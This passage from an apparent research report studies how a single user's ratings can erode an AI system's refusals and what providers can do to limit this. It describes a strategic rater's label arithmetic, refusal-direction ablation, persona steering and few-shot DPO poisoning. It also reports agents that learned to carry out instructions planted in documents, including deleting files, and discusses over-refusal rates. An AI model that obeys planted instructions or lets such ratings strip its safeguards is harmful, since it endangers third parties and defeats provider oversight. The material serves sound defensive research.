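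Real replies also differ in many ways at once. A refusal is often shorter than a compliant answer, so a user who always picks the compliant reply may teach the model to favor length. Wu found that pooled reward models also tended to score longer replies higher, with a correlation of 0.16 for clean labels and 0.39 when half the labels had been swapped, which makes the labels random. The user may need more labels than the formula gives for compliant replies to take the lead if other features absorb part of the labels' effect, or fewer if those features also favor the compliant reply.

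The single-feature toy model may also be wrong about which labels matter most. In it, pairs that differ widely on the feature have the most influence. Consistent with this, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping the pairs the model was surest about was the most efficient way to poison DPO. But when Wu swapped 30% of the labels in a pooled reward model, swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clearest ones left it largely intact.

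Inconsistent labels are easier to add. A user who picks the compliant reply only part of the time supplies some of their own opposing labels. If c is the share of picks that favor complying, the count for parity becomes

n = 2m / ((2c − 1)σ²d²).

A user who picks the compliant reply three times out of four needs 8 labels, compared with 4 for a perfectly consistent user. If the user picks it half the time, no number of labels is enough. Sincere preferences can be weakly held. Wu asked 50 online participants to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain the choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had picked, and participants noticed 9% of the time. A user who follows a simple rule, such as always rewarding compliance, is less prone to this kind of inconsistency.

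The formula also requires that at least one base reward function separate compliant replies from refusals. Otherwise, d is 0 and no number of labels will reach parity. With only two base functions, as in the experiments by Cai and colleagues, the outcome would depend heavily on what those two learned.

Some personal reward models don't learn by the rule in the calculation. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that read a user's past comparisons as part of the prompt. Reversing the labels in those comparisons changed only 14% of the predictions that had been correct, so the models made little use of which reply the user had preferred. A strategic rater would presumably have trouble moving such a model. When Wang and colleagues instead used the comparisons to update a small set of weights, reversing the labels changed 78% of the correct predictions.

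In that second design, each comparison adds a push of fixed size, even as the model's scores move toward the user's ratings. In a simplified version with one layer, Wang and colleagues proved that reversing every label exactly reverses the change in the score gap. If four identical labels closed a margin of 2, eight would produce a lead of 2, while the toy model needs 34 labels for the same lead. They tested the method on simulated users and on models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, using labels about the general quality of replies, not about refusals.

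## 2026: what happens to refusals when a user rewards compliance

A thumbs down on a needless refusal, like the one about the Linux process, may also weaken the refusal of a dangerous request the user has never made. If so, a sincere user could lose protections by accident, and a strategic user could remove them without waiting for a rare compliant reply to a dangerous request to reward. In the toy calculation, labels carried over from one kind of request to the other only if the reward model scored both with the same compliance feature.

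Ratings tend to push against caution. In the experiments in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the reward came from a judge that predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be. A regression on features of the replies estimated that cautious phrases and plain refusals lowered the reward in every setting, and that suggesting the user see a professional lowered it in two. Replies could also earn reward harmlessly, for instance by asking the user a question, so the reward allowed harmful behavior without requiring it. Human users in *Let Them Down Easy!* also rated flat refusals well below partial help.

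### One direction behind many refusals

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusals depend on a single direction in these numbers. Researchers find it by subtraction:

refusal direction = average activations on refused harmful requests − average activations on answered harmless requests.

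Removing this direction from the activations made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

This suggests that a thumbs down on a needless refusal could also weaken refusals of dangerous requests. The rating trains the policy to refuse less, and the easiest adjustment may be to weaken the direction that both kinds of refusal share instead of learning an exception for the kind of request that was rated.

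The prediction depends on whether needless refusals (over-refusals) use the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. Removing the shared direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, which confirmed the 2024 result. They then computed a separate direction for over-refusals, which occurred on legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as translating a violent sentence.

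The over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions overlapped only partly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.41, so moving the activations one unit against the over-refusal direction also moves them 0.41 units against the harmful-refusal direction. Over-refusal directions also differed from task to task, so a thumbs down on a refused translation might have little effect on refusals in other tasks. But when Maskey and colleagues removed the shared direction, harmful refusals fell more than over-refusals did. Pushing indiscriminately against all refusals could therefore remove more wanted refusals than unwanted ones.

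*OPIUM* (2026) shows the same coupling in reverse. Strengthening the refusal direction in Qwen 2.5 7B cut its compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut full answers to harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. A direction optimized for both goals beat the original model on both measures, with 27.5% harmful compliance and 61.3% full answers, but lost most of the safety gain. On Llama 3.1 8B, it barely improved on the standard direction.

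The coupling may start in safety training. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models trained to refuse harmful requests learn to react to every cue in those requests, including innocent wording. The models then also refuse harmless requests that share that wording.

### Evidence that the two kinds of refusal can separate

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones, and found practically no correlation between the two rates (−0.03). If a single tendency to refuse controlled both, models that refused fewer harmless requests should have complied with more harmful ones. On one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.2% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1 7B refused 0.3% and complied with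 29.7%. Airavata, a model developed for India, did badly on both measures, refusing 40.7% of harmless requests and complying with 11.7% of harmful ones.

The comparison shows that a model can have few wrong refusals of either kind, but because these models come from different developers with different training, it doesn't show what happens to one model when its user gives refusals low ratings.

Training experiments come closer to that question. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) reports a method that made several models answer more of the harmless requests they had wrongly refused, while keeping the models safe. Its training data included both harmful and harmless requests.

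Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran a more adversarial test on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They used reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded useful answers to harmful requests worded in one style and penalized compliance with the same requests in plain wording. After 60 training steps, the rate of harmful answers to new requests in the rewarded style had risen from 8% to 82%. It rose somewhat for one other style and barely at all for plain requests.

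Training that deliberately rewards harm therefore does not always spill over into other behavior. But Khursheed and colleagues kept the harm narrow by penalizing harmful answers everywhere else. These penalties worked like opposing labels, which a user training a personal model would not supply. The experiment changed the model's weights and used a hostile reward, but it did not fit anything to an individual user.

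Khursheed and colleagues also trained some models beforehand to follow a written set of rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. This slowed the change but didn't stop it. These models gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in the rewarded style after 60 steps, and by 120 steps they had reached about the same rate as the model without the rules. Models trained without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so that rule did not cause the delay. By the end, 92% of the rule-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% for the model without the rules. Reminding the models of their rules did not bring refusals back to near their original level.

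### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model can stop refusing a request that it still recognizes as harmful. *Minionese* describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, which found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal and showed that some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar split in a multilingual model. The signal that separated harmful from harmless requests was weak and peaked in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied a refusal grew much larger in the late layers. The two were nearly unrelated at every layer, with cosine similarities no larger than 0.10.

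This makes spillover easier to imagine, because ratings against refusals only need to weaken the step from recognizing a dangerous request to refusing it, even if the policy never learns to treat the request as safe.

Rewarding obedience might also reduce refusals without weakening the refusal direction. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found a direction for a compliant persona and added it to the activations of two models. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97% to 2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69% to 32% in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Llama, the persona direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, too little overlap for the two simply to cancel out. Removing the persona direction in a late layer restored Llama's refusal rate to 97%, while removing a random direction had no effect.

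The fall in refusals to 2% overstates the harm, because only 42% of the Llama model's replies bypassed the refusal and 56% were incoherent or otherwise degraded. Zhong and Li also added the persona directly instead of training it in through ratings. It seems plausible that a policy learning from one user's thumbs up for obedient replies would develop a similar persona direction, but this has not been tested.

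### What the model believes about its user

In September 2026, Holmov, Huang and colleagues showed in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that refusal also depends on who the model thinks is asking. They had models read conversations and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They then compressed the activations behind these answers into 128 numbers. They could read the model's beliefs from these numbers, or change them and write them back into the model.

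Four of the beliefs lay almost on one line in the model's representation, so users it represented as benign were also represented as trusting, tolerant of errors and conversational in style. A request's position on the benign–adversarial axis predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama 3.1 8B would refuse it. Moving the model's belief toward benign intent cut its refusal rate on a benchmark of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, with the requests unchanged. Random edits of the same size and changes to the model's belief about the user's gender had much less effect.

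The refusal rate leveled off at 62%, so the request itself still strongly affected whether the model refused. The intervention also required access to the model's activations, and Holmov and colleagues tested its effect on refusals in only one 8B model. The experiment involved no learning from ratings. A personal system could still reach a similar state by accumulating evidence that its user is friendly and trustworthy, though this is an inference. A strategic user would have an obvious reason to provide such evidence.

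### Memories that excuse a request

Long-term memory is one ordinary way for a system to make inferences about its user. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, January 2026) compared models with and without memories of a user's past conversations. The test requests were harmful, but the memories were truthful and innocent, nobody had planted any of them, and the models' weights stayed fixed.

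The researchers combined five memory systems with five language models and retrieved three memories for each request. Without memory, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests. With memory, the rate rose to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system. Across all combinations, GPT-4o mini had the smallest increase, from 23.1% to 26.8%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest, from 9.0% to 30.9%.

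Guo and colleagues call the cause intent legitimation, in which the model uses a memory to find an innocent reason for a harmful request. In their example, an agent that remembered a user's hiking trips assumed a dangerous question was about campfires. When the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, harmful answers rose mainly on requests related to that theme, so the content of the memories mattered more than their number. Systems that stored abstract summaries lost less safety than those that stored detailed episodes.

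Some personal information has the opposite effect. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) found that most models refused harmful tasks more often when their input included a short biography and a mention of a mental health condition. Several also refused harmless tasks more often. No ratings were involved in either effect.

### Agents that learn to act

No study found for this report tests a hostile user on a personal reward model. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may amplify extreme preferences, but they didn't test a user trying to make that happen. The closest evidence on how many labels an attack needs comes from ordinary preference training. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that ten harmless-looking preference pairs were enough to make several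 commercial models comply with over half of a benchmark's harmful requests.

Other 2026 experiments followed agents that learn from use. These agents learned to act from the user or the task, but nobody set out to make them unsafe.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had agents complete harmless tasks on websites or in simulated households and store what they learned in memory. The weights stayed fixed and no user was hostile. When the researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, harmful behavior increased for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On a test of browser agents, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

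The stored experience mostly described how to get things done, and Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more of it made the agents less safe. Longer input was not the cause, because GPT-4o's rate was 38% when they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, compared with 51% with the memories in the matching experiment. In a more realistic mixture of harmless and harmful tasks, memories of refusing limited the damage but made agents refuse harmless requests too. The two kinds of refusal are therefore also coupled in agents that learn through memory.

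### Praise for risky advice

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also released in April, added feedback from a biased user. Another language model played this user, who was shortsighted rather than hostile. It criticized safe answers that had a downside for the user and praised risky shortcuts. Only the agent's memory changed, and the researchers had already mixed misleading entries into it.

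Each of the 108 question-and-answer cases had three rounds of related questions on subjects such as health, money and food safety. After each round, the system stored the agent's reply and, in the biased version, the user's reaction. A second model counted a reply as unsafe if it encouraged the risk, played it down, left out the warning or gave overconfident advice. The table shows the share of unsafe replies for five of the nine models.

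| Model | No feedback, round 1 | No feedback, round 3 | Biased feedback, round 1 | Biased feedback, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 59% | 49% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 55% | 66% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% | 63% | 69% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 81% | 85% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 81% | 83% | 90% |

The first-round rates are nearly the same because the feedback had not yet entered memory. By the third round, all nine models were less safe with biased feedback than without it. The gap ranged from about 2 points for GPT-4o, which already gave unsafe replies in about nine cases out of ten, to 25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

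The high starting rates come largely from the misleading memories. Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies in only 21% to 32% of cases, depending on the round. The experiment therefore shows that biased reactions make an already contaminated memory worse, but it can't show how much they would corrupt a clean one.

Xie and colleagues also tried two remedies, which lowered the rates but didn't stop biased feedback from raising them. When they instructed the models to be skeptical of unsafe advice, GPT-5's rate rose from 29% to 65% after two rounds of feedback. When GPT-5 also had a tool for checking and correcting its memories, its rate rose from 16% to 46%.

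### An approving user and a stranger's instructions

*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studied a user with no bad intentions. The user asked an agent to read a file or message and carry out the task written in it, then thanked the agent for doing so. Later, the user asked only for a report or summary of a new document, to which a stranger had added an instruction, such as creating a file or adding someone to a chat channel. This stranger was the attacker and had no influence over what the agent had learned.

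The researchers tested two ways of learning. In one, a separate language model turned past conversations into written skills, which the system added to the agent's instructions while its weights stayed fixed. In the other, OpenClaw-RL changed the weights based on the user's reactions.

After 12 conversations, GPT-OSS-120B with learned skills carried out the stranger's instruction 53.5% of the time, up from 4.7%, averaged over five tasks. Training the same model's weights raised the rate from 7.2% to 46.5%. The average rose for every model under both methods, but by as little as 3 points, and results varied widely between tasks. Under weight training, the rate rose in only 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

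The user's approval was accurate each time, because the user had asked for the task. But the agent could not learn from that approval that the task was acceptable only because the user had asked. In one set of skills, the agent learned to carry out instructions found in files without checking whether the user wanted them. With such skills, the agent also took more harmful actions. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B a few of these skills and 27 harmful instructions they had selected in advance, such as deleting files or inventing calendar events. The agent carried out the harmful instruction in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 without the skills.

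The researchers then varied the feedback given to Qwen3.8-27B on one of the five tasks, which was to create a file. In each case the system learned skills, and the model's weights did not change.

| Conversations the agent learned from | Unauthorized actions afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 12 in which the user approved the agent for doing the requested task | 35.8% |
| The same 12, with criticism instead of approval | 0% |
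| 12 approved reading requests, with no task in the document | 0% |
| 12 approved tasks and 12 approved reading requests, with no task in the document | 35.0% |
| 12 approved tasks and 12 reading requests with a task in the document, where the user approved the agent for leaving it alone | 5.8% |

Doubling the number of conversations with unrelated reading requests made almost no difference, while the same number of conversations in which the user approved of holding back cut the rate from about 36% to 6%. This matches what Souly and colleagues found when they trained poisoned models on unrelated and corrective data. The exact percentages are less reliable, because in the main experiment the skills that the same model learned for the same task included checking with the user, and the rate stayed at 0%.

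The study concerns a stranger's instructions rather than the user's own harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about how quickly a hostile user could remove refusals. Wang and colleagues list attacks on agents' stored experience, including one in which the attacker chooses individually harmless tasks that together enable harmful behavior. These attacks work through memories and skills rather than preference labels. The lesson about feedback probably applies to a personal reward model, but a hostile user has no reason to approve of an agent that holds back.

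## Limiting what one user's labels can change

Most standard defenses against bad labels rely on other raters, but a personal reward model has only one rater. If that user is hostile, the provider has to set any limits on what the ratings can change.

### Defenses that need other raters

In majority voting, several people label the same pair and training uses the most common choice. With one rater, that person's choice is always the most common one.

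Outlier removal deletes labels that fit badly with the rest of the data. Suppose a user favors the compliant reply in 57 comparisons and the cautious one in three. The three look like mistakes, so the filter would delete the only labels favoring the cautious reply and make the model more extreme.

Weighting by agreement gives less influence to raters who often disagree with others about the same pairs. Nobody else labels this user's pairs, so the provider would have to compare the user's choices with the shared reward model's predictions. In the PRISM comparison by Cai and colleagues, the shared model's predictions matched users' choices only 64.4% of the time. A rule that discarded every disagreement would remove more than a third of ordinary users' labels, including all those that show how a person's taste differs from the average.

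Mathematical guarantees against poisoning mostly depend on other raters too. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculated an upper limit on the long-run damage from an attacker who watches a model learn and adapts each bad example to its current state. A user who rates replies after every update can adapt in much the same way. But the calculation assumes that each example comes from the attacker with a small fixed probability, 1% to 5% in the image classification tests, and from honest data otherwise. That assumption fails when one user supplies every label, because there is no honest data to offset the bad labels.

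One part of the analysis still holds. The learner in Bose and colleagues' experiments is a linear model with a penalty that shrinks its weights at every step. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty, each update multiplies the list of weights θ by (1 − ηλ) and then adds at most η to its length. Growth and shrinkage balance when the length reaches 1/λ, so

‖θ‖ ≤ 1/λ

whoever supplied the data. The settings that the researchers searched, with λ between 0.003 and 0.06, allow lengths of about 17 to 333. Their learner ignores an example once it scores that example above 1, so a limit of 17 leaves a determined user plenty of room. A much larger λ would tighten the limit, but it would also flatten honest preferences.

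### Two users with the same labels

A provider may not be able to tell from ratings alone which users are hostile. A crime novelist whose system keeps refusing to discuss poisons and a user who wants to poison someone might both compare the same 40 pairs of replies and choose the compliant one every time. They would then end up with the same personal reward model.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a result that shows why a better detector wouldn't help. They study agents that remember a user's preferences and have to decide whether a new, contradictory statement is a real change of mind or a claim that an attacker planted. For any rule that makes this decision,

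share of planted claims accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − TV.

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of evidence available to the rule differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are indistinguishable. The novelist and the poisoner supply identical evidence, so TV is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 1. A rule that blocks 90% of such poisoners would also block at least 90% of the sincere users who submit the same labels.

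Real users leave evidence beyond their labels, such as the rest of their conversations. Hossain and colleagues show that using the full history never makes the best achievable decision worse. Their system, CAPTURE, tracks how a user's preferences develop, sets doubtful claims aside until something confirms them, and asks the user when it is unsure, at most about once in 12 interactions. They tested it on 480 simulated conversations. In the table, the attack figures are the share of attacks that changed the agent's replies, and the middle column is the share of real preference changes that the agent followed.

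| Rule for updating memory | Fixed attacks | Real changes followed | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor the latest statement | 51.6% | 85.7% | not tested |
| Trust only the user's own messages | 20.0% | 74.1% | 22.1% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 24.7% |

The adaptive attacker had a copy of CAPTURE's weights and tried 32 paraphrases of each claim to find one that would get through. That more than doubled the attack's success and erased CAPTURE's security advantage over the simple rule, although CAPTURE still followed more of the real changes.

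In the attacks most like a hostile rater's, the user unknowingly pasted the attacker's text into the conversation, so it arrived as the user's own words. The rule that trusts the user's messages let through 43.6% of these attacks. CAPTURE let through 17.5%, or 38.1% when the attacker adapted.

Even these attacks came from a third party, and Hossain and colleagues assume that the attacker can't answer the agent's clarifying questions. A hostile user can answer them and would confirm the preference. The questions still help sincere users, who may not realize that their complaints about style are also removing warnings.

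Even if labels don't reveal a user's purpose, the provider can limit what the labels can change. For example, it could let any user train their system to describe a poisoning in a story, but let no one train it to work out a lethal dose. This limit will sometimes give the wrong result for a request, but it doesn't require the provider to judge the person.

### Checking the request behind a complaint

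One way to apply this idea is to ignore complaints about correct refusals. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this while training a shared reward model on logs of real conversations. A language model read each user's next message and rated the user's satisfaction with the previous reply on a five-level scale. After unclear cases were dropped, about 186,000 examples remained.

In a preliminary sample of 10,000 replies from the logs, 17% drew a complaint and only 1% drew praise. Some of the complaints came from people whose harmful requests the system had rightly refused. For every complaint, the researchers therefore had the language model check whether the reply was a refusal and, if so, whether the request was harmful. If both were true, they treated the complaint as unjustified and corrected the label.

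The check changed only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. Peng and colleagues then trained 4-billion-parameter reward models with and without the check. They also removed another cleaning step, which recovers implied praise from ambiguous messages. The table shows how often each model ranked the right reply higher on a standard benchmark.

| Training data | Refusal is right | Answer is right |
|---|---|---|
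| Both cleaning steps | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| No check on refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| No recovered praise | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Neither step | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the check, the model preferred an answer to a refusal on most of the sensitive requests. This is the closest evidence available on what sincere complaints do to a reward model. Nobody was attacking the model, but a few hundred ordinary complaints reversed its preference. With the check, however, the model wrongly preferred refusing on 28% of harmless requests, up from 3% without it. Removing the step that recovers praise, which has no obvious connection with safety, also changed both columns a great deal, so the exact figures probably depend on details of the data.

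Peng and colleagues didn't apply the check to a personal reward model, but the toy calculation gives an idea of what it would do. Suppose the check catches 90% of the user's labels against a justified refusal. If the provider discards those labels, the user needs ten times as many, or 40 instead of 4. If the provider instead counts each caught label as a vote for the refusal, it offsets one the check missed. A check that catches more than half of the labels then keeps the two replies from ever scoring equally, however many labels the user submits. But with this second method, whenever the check mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, the system learns the opposite of what the user said.

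A strategic user could exploit two gaps in the check. It examines complaints but not praise, so a user who thanked the system for a dangerous answer would still train it to give more such answers. It also rightly accepts complaints about needless refusals, but training on these may make the system less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

### Limiting what the personal part can change

A provider can close both gaps by restricting the personal part itself. The simplest restriction is a cap on how far the user's score can move the total:

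r(x, y) = r_shared(x, y) + clip(r_user(x, y), −c, c).

The clip function replaces values above c with c and values below −c with −c. The gap between two replies can then change by at most 2c, however many labels the user gives. A small σ² protects less because it only raises the number of labels the user needs to cause a given change.

With the cap c at 0.5, a user can overturn a refusal only if its safety margin is below 1, meaning the shared model predicts that at least 27% of people would prefer the compliant reply. One person can therefore overturn a refusal when raters are divided, but not when a large majority prefers it. The provider has to cap the total score because the effects of individually capped weights add up. With each weight capped at 0.5, ten features that each favor the compliant reply by 1 could together shift the gap by 5.

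A cap on how far one user's labels can move the scores protects only what the shared model already gets right. If the model scores refusing a dangerous request only slightly higher than complying, or even lower, as some of the reward models in *Let Them Down Easy!* did, the user needs little or no change in the scores to make compliance win. The cap also stops the user from correcting a mistaken refusal that the shared model scores far above a helpful answer. None of the research described here tests a cap on a strategic user.

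Another option is to remove compliance from the things that a user's labels can affect. If v is the direction (of length 1) that separates compliant replies from refusals in the reward model's features φ, the personal part would use

φ′ = φ − (φ · v)v.

The two replies no longer differ along v, so d is 0 and labels can't change the gap. In practice, other features would still reveal compliance, because compliant answers tend to be longer and more obliging. If these features leave d at 0.3 instead of 0, the number of labels needed rises from four to 44. The persona direction that Zhong and Li found illustrates the risk, since it reduced refusals while barely overlapping with the refusal direction.

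Removing compliance altogether also stops users from correcting needless refusals. A narrower version would remove only the direction for refusing harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.41 between that direction and the one for over-refusals, so an adjustment against over-refusals would keep 91% of its length after the provider removed the overlap. This makes the idea worth testing but doesn't show that it would work, because the measurement comes from one 8B model and describes the policy's activations, not a reward model's features.

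A stronger reference anchor, with a larger β, limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but leaves the reward model's scores unchanged. It weakens the effect of every preference equally, including harmless ones. Suppose a user's ratings put short replies 2 points ahead of long ones, and the starting policy writes each kind half the time. The best policy writes short replies 98% of the time with β at 0.5, and 73% of the time with β at 2. If the compliant reply to a harmful request also leads by 2 points, and the starting policy complies 0.1% of the time, the same increase in β cuts compliance from 5% to under 0.3%. This protection also removes much of the personalization.

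The anchor also has to stay tied to the original policy. If the provider instead anchors each training round to the policy from the previous round, then with β at 0.5 and a lead of 1 point, each round multiplies the odds of compliance by about 7. A policy that initially complied 0.1% of the time would comply 29% of the time after three rounds and 75% after four. The anchor has no effect if the system only uses the personal scores to choose among drafts, because that involves no training.

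The remaining option is a shared safety score that the user's labels can't alter. The score has to work as a veto, because if the system adds it to the personal score, enough labels can outweigh any margin, as in the toy model.

CAPTURE includes a veto of this kind. The system writes eight candidate replies, and a classifier that never sees the user's memory estimates the risk of each. The system discards every candidate above a fixed risk threshold, picks the best of the rest, and refuses if none remain. When Hossain and colleagues removed the threshold, the success rate of harmful requests that exploited a conflict between the user's preferences and safety tripled from 8.0%. Replies also followed the user's real preferences 4 percentage points more often, which is a rough estimate of how much the veto reduces personalization.

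With the threshold in place, the success rate still ranged from 8.0% to 13.5% across the memory systems tested. A veto fails when its classifier misses a harmful reply, and personalization affects how many harmful replies the classifier has to catch. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful replies at random. If a user's ratings have trained the policy to comply 96% of the time, the worst case in the toy calculation, a single draft is harmful and gets past the classifier about 5% of the time. With 16 drafts, the chance that at least one does is 54%. If the policy complies only 0.1% of the time, the chance with 16 drafts is under 0.1%. A veto therefore needs to be combined with some limit on the policy, and a provider that generates many drafts needs a much better classifier.

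### Whether this is an attack at all

Calling these users attackers assumes that the provider, rather than the user, should decide when the system refuses. People who favor user control point out that the system is usually serving an adult who asked for something legal, and that many refusals are mistakes. A user who marks down those mistaken refusals is giving the feedback the ratings were meant to collect.

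OpenAI has published a version of this position. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, calls the assistant a tool and aims to "maximize users' autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool" as far as is safe and feasible. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that control over AI shouldn't belong to a few, and that more people should help shape it. OpenAI benefits when customers like its product, so it isn't a neutral advocate.

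The case for fixed limits is that they protect people who have no say in the ratings. Someone whom a user poisons or defrauds with the system's help never agreed to let that user decide what it refuses. Unlike a preference for shorter answers, a preference for help with a weapon can affect people other than the user. OpenAI accepts such limits too. Its 2025 Model Spec contains root-level rules that users can't override, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives detailed bomb-making instructions as an example of something the model should never provide. The same post says that no idea is off limits for discussion unless the model causes significant harm to the user or others.

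The Model Spec that OpenAI released in October 2026 keeps both commitments. OpenAI sets the boundaries and users direct the model's work within them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old one and found the red lines unchanged. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticizes both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what people really want, "risking paternalism or worse". The model should raise overlooked consequences and then leave the decision to the user. These are goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

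A provider could apply the levels in the document to ratings, although OpenAI wrote them for instructions. According to Mowshowitz, guidelines are weak defaults that context can override, while a user has to override user-level principles explicitly. A thumbs down is indirect evidence of what someone wants, so by analogy, ratings alone could change length, tone and routine caveats, but removing warnings about drug interactions would require the user to confirm the change. Neither ratings nor confirmation could change the red lines. Asking for confirmation wouldn't stop a hostile user, but it would keep a sincere one from losing a protection by accident.

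This arrangement leaves some disagreements unresolved. Someone who thinks adults may take their own risks would let users switch off every warning that protects only themselves, but OpenAI's post counts significant harm to the user as a reason for limits. The novelist's questions about poison are harder, because a refusal that frustrates the novelist may protect someone from the other user. With fixed limits, the assistant will sometimes refuse the novelist, and the novelist's ratings can't change that.

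The novelist's complaint can still influence the shared model. If many people mark down the same refusal, the provider has evidence that the safety margin is too wide and can narrow it for everyone. A hostile user's label is only one of many in the shared model, and people who think the refusal was right can rate it highly.
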